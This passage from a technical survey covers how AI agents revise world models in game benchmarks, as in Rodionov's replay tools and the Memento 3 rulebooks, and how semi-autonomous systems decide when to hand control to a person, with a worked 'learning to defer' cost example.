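The program alone clearly helped in only one of the four settings and hurt in both settings with GPT-5.5, perhaps because maintaining it took effort away from solving the game. The version with replay tools always performed best, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many cost-weighted tokens as the text version. A stronger model or more reasoning often mattered more than the choice of version.

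In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text version completed every level and scored 96.0%. The version with replay tools scored 98.8% at more than three times the cost. A strong model can therefore do well in these games with a written world model. Replay tools helped at the next lower effort setting, where the text version left five levels unsolved and the version with tools solved them all.

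Each version played each game only once per setting, so small differences could be due to chance. Even the replay version sometimes got stuck on a wrong idea. With GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, it scored 4.8% on a game where the text version scored 90.6%. In a batch that Rodionov discarded after a technical failure, the replay version used 1,008 actions on a level that took people 61. Rodionov later prompted struggling agents to look for overlooked evidence and form a different plan. The score rose from 74.8% to 82.0%, though he had also made another change to the software.

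Rodionov also warns that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games became public, so their training may have included information about the games. Hiding the games' names reduces this risk but does not remove it.

### When several rules fit the evidence

A program can reproduce every past move and still contain the wrong rule. *MEMENTO 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a box that stops at a wall in column 7. If every wall so far has been in column 7, "boxes stop at walls" and "boxes stop at column 7" both reproduce the past moves, but only the first still works when a wall appears in another column.

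Memento 3 keeps a *rulebook*, a text file with the agent's current rules and open questions, and writes a program to match it. When a prediction fails, the agent decides whether the rule was wrong or the program implemented it incorrectly. It accepts a revised program only if the language model judges it faithful to the rulebook and the program reproduces all recorded screens exactly. In one game, the rulebook went through 11 versions, one of which reversed an earlier rule about the cursor.

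With Claude Opus 5, the system scored 100% on the 25 public games and used 44% as many actions as people. The rulebook accounts for only a small part of this performance. When Zhao and colleagues removed it on three games, the agent still scored 100% but needed 677 actions instead of 617. Rodionov's warning about public games also applies to this result.

An agent can also keep a wrong rule because it never does anything that would expose the error, as with the robot that kept using the old bridge. Zhao and colleagues therefore tried keeping two rulebooks, each with its own program, and choosing between their plans at random. This reduced the number of actions from 899 to 597 on one long game, which is promising but limited evidence.

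The same approach produced a controller for Atari Pong that won three games 21–0 after learning from about 9,500 frames. Trained agents such as IMPALA needed 200 million frames. Pong moves continuously and the learned model made some errors in predicting the screen, so the controller did not need perfect predictions to win. Testing it against the opponent that stops after returning the ball would show whether it can cope when a rule changes.

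### Handing over in time

Some tasks still need a person. In *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Zilberstein (2015) distinguishes systems that only stop and wait from those that include human help in their plans. The Mars rover Curiosity enters a safe mode when it detects certain irregularities, and engineers on Earth work out what to do. A robot vacuum cleaner could instead plan to clean the ground floor, message its owner to be carried upstairs, and continue there.

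A system that plans for human help must allow for people who respond late or make mistakes. Zilberstein calls a state *live* if the system can still reach its goal, with human help if necessary. A rover with a flat battery and no way to recharge it has reached a dead end. He proposes that planners prioritize staying in a live state over doing the task efficiently.

A live state is not always safe, though. A driverless taxi waiting in an intersection for a reply from remote staff is in a live state because it can still finish the trip, but it may block an ambulance. Its designers also have to prevent it from waiting where it would endanger others.

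A person can help only if alerted early enough. Research that Zilberstein cites found that drivers who do not look across a curve 5 to 8 seconds before reaching it fail to slow down enough. Suppose a driver who has been reading needs 10 seconds to assess the road and take control. At 25 metres per second, the car covers 250 metres in that time, so it has to alert the driver at least that far ahead. If its cameras recognise a closed lane only from 100 metres away, the car has to slow down or stop by itself.

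Because a supervisor may have lost track of the situation, the request should also state how much time is available, what the system expected, what it observed instead and what it is doing now. Any question should come with the evidence behind it. Such evidence might have prevented the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. A software agent should list the actions it has already taken, or the person may overlook an old entry, such as the starting point left in a map. The system and the supervisor both need to confirm who is in control.

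### Learning when to ask

*Learning to defer* means training a system to decide which cases to pass to a person. The decision depends on the person's abilities as well as the machine's. If m is the expected loss when the machine acts, h the expected loss when the person acts, and c the cost of asking, the system should ask when

h + c < m

Suppose a failure costs 100 and asking costs 5.

| Situation | Machine fails | Person fails | Loss if the machine acts | Loss if it asks | Better choice |
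|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 1% | 1% | 1 | 6 | Act |
| Closed lane | 30% | 5% | 30 | 10 | Ask |
| Image blurred by fog | 30% | 28% | 30 | 33 | Act |

A rule based only on the machine's confidence would treat the closed lane and the fog alike, but asking is worthwhile only for the closed lane. In the fog, stopping may be better than asking or driving on. Stopping also matters when many machines ask at once. If a queue raises the penalty for asking from 5 to 40, the total penalty for asking about the closed lane is 45. Asking is then no longer worthwhile, but driving on still carries a 30% chance of failure.

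Learning to defer is limited because its estimates of failure come from past cases. A car whose training never included a police officer hidden by traffic might estimate a 1% chance of failure and drive on without asking for help. The method therefore works best for difficulties that developers already know about, and an alarm based on prediction error has to cover at least some of the others.

### Plans, models and goals

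The methods differ most in what they can revise.

| Method | What it can revise | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair of an explicit model | The plan and selected parts of the model | Designers must write the model and the possible changes | The change requires a concept outside that list |
| Weight updates during the task, as in AdaJEPA and OpTTA | The plan and learned predictions | Extra computation after each move | New distinctions and changed goals |
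| Written world model | The plan, the model and a guess about the goal | A capable language model and many calls to it | The agent applies its notes inconsistently or overlooks evidence |
| Program with a replay check | The same as a written model | In Rodionov's main tests, about 2 to 3 times as many tokens as text | Chance events and situations not yet visited |
| Handover to a person | The plan, the model and the goal | The person's time and the delay | Short warning, many requests at once, a wrong answer |

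The table suggests first trying the repairs that take less time and computation when a mistake would do little harm. On a slippery floor, changing the friction value is faster than asking a language model to rewrite a program, and the result is easier to check. The rewrite is worth the extra time and computation for a conveyor belt, because no friction value can explain the belt's effect.

None of the automatic methods determines what to do about the injured cyclist. OPINE-World revises only its guess about what wins a game. Driving past the cyclist might not cause a prediction error that would set off an alarm. A learned rule for deferring would trigger a request only if its training had counted leaving an injured person as a loss.

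The dispatcher could change the robot's goal immediately but receives no request for help. Designers can add a rule requiring the robot to call for help whenever it sees a person lying on the ground, but that covers only a case they have already imagined. An operator could look for other cases by reviewing a random sample of deliveries that appeared to go well. This review might help later cyclists, though it would come too late for the first.
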